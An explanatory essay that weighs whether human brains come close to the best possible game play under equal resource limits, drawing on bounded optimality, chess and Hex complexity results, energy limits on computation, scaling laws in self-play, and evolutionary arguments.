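# Whether biological cognition is near the computational optimum for game playing

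## What "near the optimum" means for a game player

People play board games, card games and fast physical games with great skill, but computers now play many of them better. This doesn't settle how close human brains, and biological learners generally, come to the best possible play, because a fair comparison has to hold energy, time, memory and experience equal. A champion is near the optimum if no possible device could play much better under the same limits.

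Defeats of human champions do not show whether biological cognition is near the computational optimum, because the winning programs were not limited to a brain's resources. *Green AI* (2019) reports that the best version of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, needed 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors to play a single game, at a cost of over 1,000 dollars an hour. Games are still useful for studying the question because the rules are fixed, the result is a number, and for some games researchers know exactly what the best play is.

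### Perfect play in a game with four endings

Perfect play always secures the best result the rules allow, whoever the opponent is. In a game such as chess, with no dice and no hidden cards, every position has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. Players look for this value by searching through possible moves and replies before they choose a move. Each position they examine is called a node. Researchers have proved the value of the starting position for a few games, which are called solved. Some cards in poker are hidden, so the usual measure is exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent would win on average against a given strategy.

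A very small game illustrates the calculation. The first player chooses move A or move B, the opponent makes one of two replies, and the game ends. A win scores 1 for the first player, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| First player's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Result against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first player reasons backwards from the endings. A sensible opponent answers B with reply 2, so B is worth 0 and the win shown in the table never happens. A is worth ½, so A is the perfect move and the value of the game is a draw. This procedure is called minimax because the opponent minimises the first player's result after each move, and the first player chooses the move with the maximum remaining value.

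Suppose a player has time to inspect only two of the four endings. It knows that each ending is equally likely to be a win, a draw or a loss, and that its opponent sees all four. Its best plan is to inspect both endings of one move, say A, then play A if it guarantees at least a draw and otherwise play B unseen. In the game above, it finds two draws under A and plays A, which is the correct move.

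If one number changes so that B wins after either reply, the limited player still sees the same two draws, plays A again, and accepts a draw in a game it could have won. This is a plain error, but it follows from a sound policy, because against a good opponent an unseen move is worth only 0.28 on average, less than the guaranteed half point.

Across the 81 possible versions of this game, the plan averages 0.432 a game, compared with 0.451 for perfect play, and it picks the wrong move in 3 versions. No other way of using two looks does better. A player who spends one look on each move, for example, averages 0.389, so that player could improve without any more looks.

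### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave this idea an exact form. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs a program $l^*$ for which

$$V(l^*, M, \mathbf{E}) = \max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $l$ is any one of them. $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of possible situations, each with its probability. For chess, that could be tournament games against some population of grandmasters. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average result of running program $l$ on machine $M$ across those situations. "Max" is the highest average any program in $L_M$ achieves, and $l^*$ is a program that achieves it. In the small game, $M$ is a player with two looks, $\mathbf{E}$ is the 81 versions, and $l^*$ is the plan that scores 0.432.

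The restriction to programs that $M$ can run is important. Older definitions of rationality required the best conceivable behaviour, even if no machine could produce it in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end chooses the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Under tournament rules, it would lose on time. For simple tasks with a known deadline, they proved that the best program runs the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For example, if three procedures have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, the second is optimal for a six-second deadline because the third would finish one second late.

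The optimum is much harder to identify for chess. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected tournament score, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which.

Nobody can list the programs a brain could run, so the evidence has to be indirect. A single device that plays better than people with no more resources would show that people are not at the optimum, but a failure to build one might only reflect the limits of the engineers' skill.

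We must also choose what $M$ stands for. If $M$ is the human brain as it is, including its slow neurons, the question is whether a champion has learned the best program that a brain can run. If $M$ can be any device with the same energy, time and memory, a champion could be running the brain's best program and still be far from the best player possible within those limits. The engineer's challenge above uses this broader meaning, which sets a harder standard for the brain.

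Computational limits can change which strategies are good, as well as how well a player can play. In chess without limits, there is always a best move, and a perfect player loses nothing by playing it every time. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, studied players who can memorise strong replies before the game, with a penalty for each position memorised. If a player always responds in the same way, the opponent has fewer positions to memorise. Orton proved that, in this model, strategies that do well at equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing strategy alone) must be partly random. Some of the variation in human play that looks like inconsistency might therefore be useful, though the theorem does not show how much.

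### Four yardsticks

Absolute strength is the most familiar measure of a player, and it ignores cost altogether. Chess players express it as an Elo rating, a number assigned so that the difference between two players predicts their average score. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula for player A against player B:

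$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings, and $E_A$ is A's expected score per game, with a draw counted as half a point. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games, that can mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) also gives 0.76. Real results had drifted from the table, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed the whole rating scale to bring them back into line.

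Elo has two weaknesses as a measure of distance from the optimum. It assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. It is also relative, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no predictions. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, solved the second problem for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so Jones set perfect play at zero and rated everything else below it. A player rated −50 is therefore expected to win about 43 of 100 games against a perfect player.

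Nobody can anchor chess ratings in this way, because there is no perfect chess player to put at zero. The usual substitute is a strong chess program, or engine. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) added up the expected points that players lost per game by departing from an engine's preferred moves. Magnus Carlsen lost 0.41 points a game in world championship matches, and Viswanathan Anand lost 0.40. The best version of the engine Stockfish scored −0.29. A true distance from perfect play can't be negative, so Stockfish was stronger than the engines used to evaluate it. Ismail also rated Carlsen slightly above Anand overall, because Carlsen's opponents made more mistakes. Playing perfectly guarantees the value of the game, which is a somewhat different skill from beating fallible people by the widest margin.

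Strength per unit of energy or time takes account of the resources a player uses. This matters because strength rises fairly steadily with computation. In Jones's experiments, a program with twice the computation of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar steady climb in Connect Four and Pentago, which stops only when the programs reach perfect play. Until then, a higher rating may reflect only greater computation. It is fairer to ask whether any rival is at least as strong while using fewer resources. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, applied this test to DeepMind's series of Go programs. They eliminated the earliest AlphaGo because its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played better with less computation and without human games to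 learn from.

A player can be weak and use a lot of resources yet still think well, because the quality of its thinking depends on how it uses the looks it has. In the small game, two players with the same budget scored 0.432 and 0.389, and the difference came entirely from where they looked. Psychologists call human behaviour resource-rational when it strikes the best balance between the quality of a decision and the resources used in thinking about it.

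The remaining yardstick is how much experience a player needs to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests built on this definition, points out that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill. A program that reaches master level after millions of games has the same rating as a person who gets there after thousands, but the person learned far more efficiently.

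### The accounting problem

Any measure of efficiency depends on which resources are counted. Jones trained programs to play Hex using versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play). He varied the computation spent on training and on search during play, and found that each could replace the other. With ten times more training, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one node per move. A measure that counted only the computation used during play would therefore rate a heavily trained program as very efficient, because it would leave out the training.

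This is why *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) asks researchers to state whether a program used its resources in training or during play. Researchers still have to decide how to count those resources. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate the resources needed to create a system from those needed for each use, and note that the average total per use falls towards the second figure as the number of uses grows. Suppose a program takes a million units of energy to train and one unit to play a game. If it plays once, that game uses 1,000,001 units in total. If copies of it play a million games, the average is two units per game.

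Human champions need training too. Their years of practice train a single brain that nobody can copy, so all of that training counts toward one career. Players also prepare openings before a match, and Orton notes that they typically spend much more time on preparation than at the board. Evolution shaped the brain before any of this practice began. The brain looks extremely inefficient if all of evolution is counted toward one chess player, but the share for each chess move is close to zero if evolution is divided among everyone who has ever lived and everything else they used their brains for.

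Programs also inherit resources of this kind. The early versions of AlphaGo learned from the games of strong human players, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count this as a resource, measured by those players' ratings. Even a program that starts from random settings and never sees a human game has a design that human brains worked out. If we count evolution among the human champion's resources, we should count some of it among the program's too.

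No way of counting the resources a player uses is neutral. Counting only the energy used during play favours whoever trained longest beforehand. Including a lifetime of learning favours people over programs that need millions of games, unless the training is divided among enough copies of the program. Claims that brains are efficient or inefficient players therefore mean little without a stated method of counting.

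### The rival claims

*Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes Chollet's description of intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and reports his view that people are close to that bound. Towell agrees about learning from few examples but disputes the claim for intelligence in general, arguing that a learner well fitted to one class of problems must do worse on another.

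A narrower claim is that brains are near the optimum only per unit of resource. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the brain as a physical learning machine, argues this for energy, space and speed, among other measures. It does not directly address how well the learned algorithms suit the task, which it calls software, and that is a large omission for a game player. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects the energy argument.

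Others hold that people are far below the optimum. In *Human level far below the optimum*, a post on a Go forum, bayu (2017) reasoned that progress should slow as play nears perfection, yet Go programs had passed the best professionals with no sign of slowing. Another member replied that the pace was due in large part to the resources DeepMind had put in. A commenter in the online discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy* argues that constraints such as calorie supply and the width of the birth canal limit how intelligent it is worthwhile for a human to be, and that most of these limits do not apply to machines in the same way. That may well be true, but it mostly shows that more resources would improve play, and the engineer in the opening question is limited to the resources the brain has.

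## What computational complexity says about perfect play

Searching every line of a chess game to the end takes far too long. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives reasons to think that no cleverer program would avoid this difficulty. If so, every physical player, whether brain or machine, can only approximate perfect play. The proofs are strong, but they do not show that a champion's approximation is about as good as any other.

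### Why perfect play is hard on large boards

Suppose a problem takes *n* symbols to write down. The problem belongs to the class P if some program can solve it in at most *n<sup>c</sup>* steps, where *c* is a fixed number. It belongs to EXPTIME if some program can solve it in at most 2 to the power *n<sup>c</sup>* steps. For *n* = 50, *n*<sup>3</sup> is 125,000 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>15</sup>. Computer scientists usually call problems in P tractable and harder ones intractable.

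This scheme cannot classify ordinary chess, because the board has only one size. The number of positions is finite, so a large enough table could list a perfect move for each, and looking up a move would take a fixed time. Theorists therefore study chess on an *n*×*n* board, with one king per side and more of the other pieces, and ask whether White can force a win from a given position.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. This means that some program solves it in exponential time, and that a fast program can turn any other EXPTIME problem into a chess position that White wins exactly when the answer is yes. A fast program for *n*×*n* chess would therefore give a fast program for every problem in EXPTIME. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rule on repeated positions, and for checkers in 1984. Lichtenstein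 and Sipser (1980) had already shown that Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Chess is hard because the two players' choices alternate. A move wins for White if White has a good answer to every reply, and so on to the end of the game. *can we solve chess one day* (2010), a blog post, describes this network of positions as typical of "alternating computation". A position takes little memory to write down, but the alternation allows a game to encode a calculation that takes exponentially long. The post includes a line of perfect endgame play in which White takes three moves, two of them checks, to reach the same position with Black to move. Chess players know this trick, but the post doesn't explain why White needs it there.

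The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some EXPTIME problems have no polynomial-time solution. The proof can be sketched with a program D that reads the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. D takes exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program F always gave the same answers as D. Adding blank lines to F's text increases *n* without changing what F does, so with enough of them F finishes within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps when run on its own text. D then gives the opposite answer to F on that text, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. No polynomial-time program can therefore match D on every input. A polynomial-time program for chess on boards of any size could match D, because each input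 to D can be converted quickly into a chess position whose solution gives D's answer, so no such chess program exists.

This result is unconditional, whereas most claims that a problem is intractable assume that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. That assumption is widely believed but unproved. A message in the mailing-list discussion *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* cites the chess theorem as evidence that heuristics may capture much of the game, but that a large core of tactics will always resist simple analysis.

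### What the proofs leave open

None of this shows that ordinary chess is hard, because the theorem only describes how the work grows with the size of the board. A program that took 2<sup>*n*/100</sup> seconds on a board with *n* squares would count as intractable because its running time grows exponentially, yet it would solve a 64-square board in under two seconds.

The large-board game also omits a rule of tournament chess that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If we include this rule and let the limit grow only polynomially with the board, the problem falls into PSPACE, and nobody has proved that PSPACE problems are harder than those in P. Manurung's *Computational Intractability of Fischer Random Chess* draws this distinction and also notes that the 1981 theorem covers arbitrary legal positions, not games from one fixed setup. In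 Hex, these two problems differ greatly in difficulty. John Nash showed with a short argument that the first player can win from any empty board, although his argument does not reveal the winning moves, while judging arbitrary positions is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

The huge number of possible chess games isn't enough to make chess hard either. In nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. To play perfectly, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and tries to leave an even number of ones in every column. Fraenkel pointed out that nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, and asked whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. In Fraenkel's view, a strategy can be good even if the game it wins lasts exponentially long, so the length of a game isn't the obstacle.

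For comparing brains and machines, the largest gap in the complexity results is that they don't limit how close a fast player can come to perfect play. The theorem about *n*×*n* chess guarantees that any fast player will misjudge some positions on large enough boards, but these could be only one position in a billion, or only positions that good players never reach. One imperfect player could therefore still be enormously better than another. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, concludes that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability, because its theorems are mainly about programs that must solve every case of a problem. This goes a little too far, since the chess theorem does rule out perfect fast play on large boards.

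### The energy needed to solve chess

Physics offers a more direct test of whether perfect chess is possible on a real board. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a device must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases one bit of information:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is 2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

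We also need the number of legal chess positions, which Tromp (2025) estimates in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. He found a way to number 8.7 × 10<sup>45</sup> arrangements that include every legal position, then drew two million of them at random. For each one, he and his collaborators looked for either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can. They found that 112,754 were legal. After a small correction for positions numbered more than once, this gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, with a margin of error of about 0.6%.

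A device that erased one bit for each of these positions would release at least 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules. Humanity would take more than two thousand years to use that much energy at its present rate. A brain running on 20 watts would take over 160,000 times the age of the universe.

However, a proof of the game's value doesn't need every position. In the previous section's game with four endings, checking the two draws under A and the loss under B is enough to prove that the value is a draw. The reduction is much larger in long games. To prove that White can secure a draw, we need only one good move for White in each position, along with every reply by Black. If each side has 30 choices at every turn and makes five moves, there are 30<sup>10</sup> lines, or about 590 trillion, but the proof needs only 30<sup>5</sup> of them, or about 24 million.

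In the best case, then, the proof covers roughly the square root of the total number of positions, or 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> out of 4.82 × 10<sup>44</sup>. Erasing one bit for each of them takes about 65 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in just over three seconds. Proving that chess is exactly a draw would require a second tree showing that Black can also secure a draw, which would roughly double the energy.

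These figures depend on generous assumptions. The square root is only a rough guess for chess, because it suits a regular tree and different lines in chess often lead to the same position. One bit per position is also very little, since it takes about 149 bits to specify a chess position. If the device erased all 149 each time, it would use nearly 10,000 joules, which is still less than a brain uses in ten minutes. The estimate falls if we ignore positions that require a pawn to have reached the far side and become another piece. Gourion proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> legal diagrams without such promotions. Erasing one bit for each diagram would take at most 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, about four years' output from a large power station. Erasing one bit for only the square root of that number of diagrams would take a fiftieth of a joule.

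Thermodynamics alone therefore does not show that brains are near the computational optimum. The 65-joule figure assumes that the player already knows a correct move for White in every position the proof covers, but finding those moves is the hard part. The computers that solved checkers in 2007 did thousands of times more work than a square-root rule would suggest. Brains are also slow. Even if all 86 billion neurons in a human brain fired 100 times a second, far more than the brain can sustain, and each signal dealt with one position, the 65-joule proof would take about 80 years.

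Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, made a similar argument from different physics in the 1960s. He used *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup> to convert a computer's mass to energy, then divided by Planck's constant, because quantum mechanics limits how finely a device can measure energy in a given time. He concluded that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. *Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post, gives the usual example of a computer the size of the Earth, which could process about 10<sup>93</sup> bits if it ran for as long as the Earth has existed.

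A common estimate for the number of possible move sequences in chess is 10<sup>120</sup>, so even this computer couldn't list them all. But many sequences pass through the same positions, and at Bremermann's rate, a single gram of matter could process one bit for every legal position in about 2.4 milliseconds. Chess looks impossible if we count sequences but not if we count positions, and good methods can avoid examining most of either. For example, a hundred names have about 10<sup>158</sup> possible orders, but a sorting program can alphabetize them with fewer than 600 comparisons. Bremermann thought that problems with vast numbers of possibilities would require better methods because faster machines would not be enough.

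### How the cost of perfect play grows in Hex

In Hex, researchers can measure how much computation a learner needs in practice, because they can compare its play with perfect play. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training and matched them against each other in about 700 million games. The best networks split their games evenly with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

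The minimum computation needed to reach perfect play rose sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one cell, or about 118,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Complexity theory would lead us to expect this exponential growth, but the actual amount of computation was small. A single graphics card reached near-perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours. If the trend continued, the same card would need about six days for 11×11 and nearly 100,000 years for 19×19. The 19×19 figure goes ten steps beyond the data, so it only illustrates how quickly the computation would grow.

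The number of possible positions grows much faster with board size than the amount of training needed to learn the game. Moving from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white. This multiplies the number of positions by more than a hundred million, yet about seven times as much training was enough. The networks couldn't have learned the positions one by one, so they must have found patterns that apply to many positions. An even score against MoHex means that a network rarely made a mistake that lost a game it should have won, though it doesn't prove that the network would play the right move in every position.

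Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength that might mark the discovery of a key insight, and found none. Once a network had begun to improve on random play, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, until it levelled off at perfect play. It did not level off earlier, at a point that might correspond to the best a practical player can do. Human strength was not a special point on this path either. Jones notes that computers overtook people on large Hex boards only in 2020, long after they did in chess.

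Jones also suggests a simple model of how the extra computation helps. Suppose two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. The player with more draws wins two thirds of the time, just as Hex programs with twice their opponent's computation did. Stronger players may therefore have a larger pool of strategies to choose from, although Jones accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

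*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes these results, and similar ones for Connect Four and Pentago, in terms of Bradley–Terry strength, $\gamma$, which is the Elo rating on a different scale. Adding 400 Elo points multiplies $\gamma$ by ten. In these games, $\gamma$ follows a power law in computation, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies $\gamma$ by the same factor. Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase correspond to $\gamma$ growing as computation to the power 1.25. $\gamma$ also follows a power law in network size, which lets researchers predict the best network size for a given training budget.

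All these results come from fairly small games and versions of one training method, AlphaZero. They show that a certain amount of computation is enough for near-perfect play, but a better method might need much less, so the curves don't show the computational optimum.

Jones was surprised at how easily extra training could replace search during play. He had thought search would take much less computation, because it only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. An experienced person who plays well at a glance may have made a similar exchange, with years of practice reducing the need to search during play.

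### Limits on thinking, and on learning to think like people

If a problem is intractable for machines, it is presumably intractable for brains too. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij examined this idea as a constraint on psychology, called the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people's mental capacities are limited to problems a brain could solve with realistic resources. A theory in which players work out the exact value of any position on a board of any size would fail this test, so players must be computing something easier.

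Van Rooij thought that polynomial time was too strict a definition of "tractable". For some problems, the work grows exponentially with only one feature of the problem, and people can manage them if that feature stays small. For example, someone who considers three candidate moves at each turn and looks four turns ahead has 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, lines to examine, however large the board is. The number of lines grows exponentially with the number of turns, which may be why people don't look very far ahead. The same constraint applies to any machine with limited resources, so the thesis cannot show whether people or machines come closer to the optimum.

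A much stronger claim is that machines cannot learn to behave like people at all, at least within any realistic time. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a mathematical proof of this. They imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations and of how people behave in them from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The engineer wants a program $A$ that satisfies

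$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, $s$ is a situation that takes $n$ bits to describe, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation $s$. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. For example, if people might show two of ten possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The program has to beat the guessing rate by a small margin $\epsilon(n)$, which must shrink no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in $n$.

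Most of the assumptions favour the engineer. The examples contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method only needs to succeed with a small probability. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist within the available memory, and it may be quick to run. Any remaining difficulty must come from finding that program.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs of inputs and yes-or-no answers, and we know that either some small, efficient program predicts every answer or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Earlier work had shown that telling these cases apart is intractable. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. We could feed it examples from the source, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If any of the programs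 beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist. The learning method would then solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future can only be "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof changes the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ partway through. At first $\mathcal{D}$ describes human behaviour, but later it can be any source that a computer can sample from efficiently, including sources designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour has far more structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, which rules out most conceivable sources.

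If the proof worked, Guerzhoy adds, it would also show that no program could learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. Networks succeed at such tasks partly because their design suits the data, and the proof doesn't address whether some design might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is easy to learn, but repairing the proof would require defining that behaviour precisely and then showing that it is hard to learn.

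This objection seems decisive against the published proof. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every source of a very broad kind, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the sources such a method cannot learn. Van Rooij and Guest restate the original conclusion in a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without addressing Guerzhoy's criticism, though they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

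A board game is a clear example of such a task, and the 2024 paper describes chess as a fixed problem in a specific domain. Even a valid version of the proof would therefore have little bearing on game-playing programs. It would also concern resemblance to people rather than playing strength. A program that learns through self-play uses no examples of human behaviour, so difficulty in copying people would not stop it from beating them.

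Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If this task is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard view that P does not equal NP. The argument has the same weakness as applying the *n*×*n* theorems to ordinary chess, because intractability describes how work grows as cases get larger, and the Earth is a single case. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success is little evidence of how much computation a more direct method would need.

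## Whether evolution should have made brains near-optimal players

The other general argument that people are near-optimal players is based on the hundreds of millions of years evolution had to improve brains. It starts from how much energy a brain uses. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, report that the human brain makes up only 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy. In newborns, the share of energy is 60%.

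Animals of the same species differ slightly in how their brains work, and their young inherit some of these differences. An animal whose brain does the same work on less energy has more left for growing, fighting infection and raising young, so it tends to leave more descendants. After enough generations, only efficient brains should remain. Human brains evolved this way too, so people should be close to the best game players possible for the energy their brains use.

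Most of this argument is ordinary biology, but the last step, from an efficient brain to a near-optimal game player, is doubtful. Selection favoured animals that found food and escaped predators, and a brain that does those things efficiently may still be poor at chess.

### How biologists use optimality models

An optimality model has a goal, a set of constraints and a trade-off. In *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins take the goal to be fitness, roughly an animal's success in leaving descendants. They value each action by its effect on future reproduction, so they can compare actions as different as feeding and hiding. The constraints are the limits on what the animal can do, and the trade-off arises because more of one good thing means less of another.

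In the 1970s, the biologist Geoffrey Parker applied this method to dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays the search for another female. Parker calculated that the best duration was about 41 minutes, and real flies took about 36.

We can build a similar model of a brain. Suppose a brain uses *x* units of energy, and the benefit of its thinking grows with the square root of *x*, so that each extra unit helps less. If each unit of energy costs the animal *c* in fitness, its total fitness is

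$$W(x) = 2\sqrt{x} - cx$$

Fitness is highest when *x* = 1/*c*<sup>2</sup>. If *c* is 1, the best brain uses one unit of energy and gives a fitness of 1. A brain that used four units would think twice as well, but the animal's fitness would fall to zero because the energy the brain used would cancel out the benefit of better thinking. The evolutionary argument therefore shows at most that brains play well for the energy they use, and even a perfectly optimised brain can be easy to outplay.

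Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this style of reasoning in 1979, objecting to biologists who treated every trait as the best solution to some problem. They compared many traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Similarly, a useful trait may be a by-product of selection for something else, and chance or the way an organism develops may prevent a trait from reaching its best value. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, these ideas were very controversial at first but are now textbook biology.

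Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, replied that this criticism does not defeat optimality models, because biologists usually claim less for them than Gould and Lewontin supposed. In what Potochnik calls the strong use, a biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on a trait, so the trait should match the predicted optimum exactly. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model describes selection's influence correctly, and the trait may fall short of the optimum for other reasons. Potochnik finds that biologists seldom test whether a trait has reached its optimum, which suggests that they seldom intend the strong use.

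This is a good defence of the models, but it doesn't help the argument about brains. Concluding that brains are near-optimal requires something close to the strong claim, which biologists rarely make or test. There is also some reason to doubt that claim for the human brain. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model in which selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and large brains evolve as a by-product. By the time of *Homo sapiens*, brain size in the model has become slightly harmful to fitness. This is only one model, and it concerns the brain's size rather than its energy efficiency, but it shows that an organ that uses a lot of energy need not evolve to its optimal size.

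### Why a better player might not have evolved

Bostrom and Sandberg proposed that anyone with an idea for improving the human body through medicine should first explain why people have not already evolved that way. Likewise, anyone who claims that a device using as much energy as the brain could play chess much better than a champion should explain why human brains don't already play that well.

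One of their answers is that the trade-offs have changed. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, so a brain that used more energy could be a serious disadvantage. In the model above, halving the penalty for using energy raises the best amount from one unit to four, but a brain that evolved when food was scarce would still use one. The demands on the brain have changed too. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that hunter-gatherers needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, and had little use for shutting out everything else. A tournament chess player has to concentrate on one board for hours.

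Board games are also too recent for selection to have done much about them. Suppose a mutation starts in one person in 10,000 and raises fitness by 0.1%. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 0.1% per generation, so the time it takes to reach half the population is about

$$\frac{\ln 9999}{0.001} \approx 9{,}200 \text{ generations}$$

Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that this spread takes 230,000 years, assuming 25 years per generation. Chess is roughly 1,500 years old, or about 60 generations. For a mutation for chess skill to spread that far in 60 generations, it would have needed to raise fitness by more than 15%, and it is hard to believe that good chess players ever had 15% more children. Go is older, but the same difficulty applies.

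People can be efficient at a skill that is too recent to have evolved. In *Primed for Reading*, a review of a book by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, Boyd (2010) points out that reading arose only a few thousand years ago, so the brain machinery it uses cannot have evolved for that purpose. Yet most people can read two or three times faster than they can follow speech. In Boyd's account, scribes, priests and printers gradually devised the writing systems that make this possible. Games have also changed over the centuries to suit their players, but the comparison is imperfect because a good script is easy to read, while a board game that people found easy to play perfectly would soon bore them.

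Bostrom and Sandberg also answer that our goals differ from reproductive fitness. They compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. The technician can improve on the car in this way because nobody designed it to collect rain. Chess players want to win, but evolution selected for reproduction, so a brain could be excellent for leaving descendants and still have much room for improvement at chess. By the same reasoning, a brain that was better at chess might have hidden drawbacks. A person who remembered every position from every game, for example, might find it harder to learn something else.

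Their remaining answer is that evolution can't reach some designs. Cells work with proteins in water, so animals are very unlikely to evolve silicon chips, however useful these would be. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres per second, and neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. A brain therefore can't examine millions of positions one after another, as a chess engine does. This limit makes a human champion less than optimal only if the comparison includes devices other than brains.

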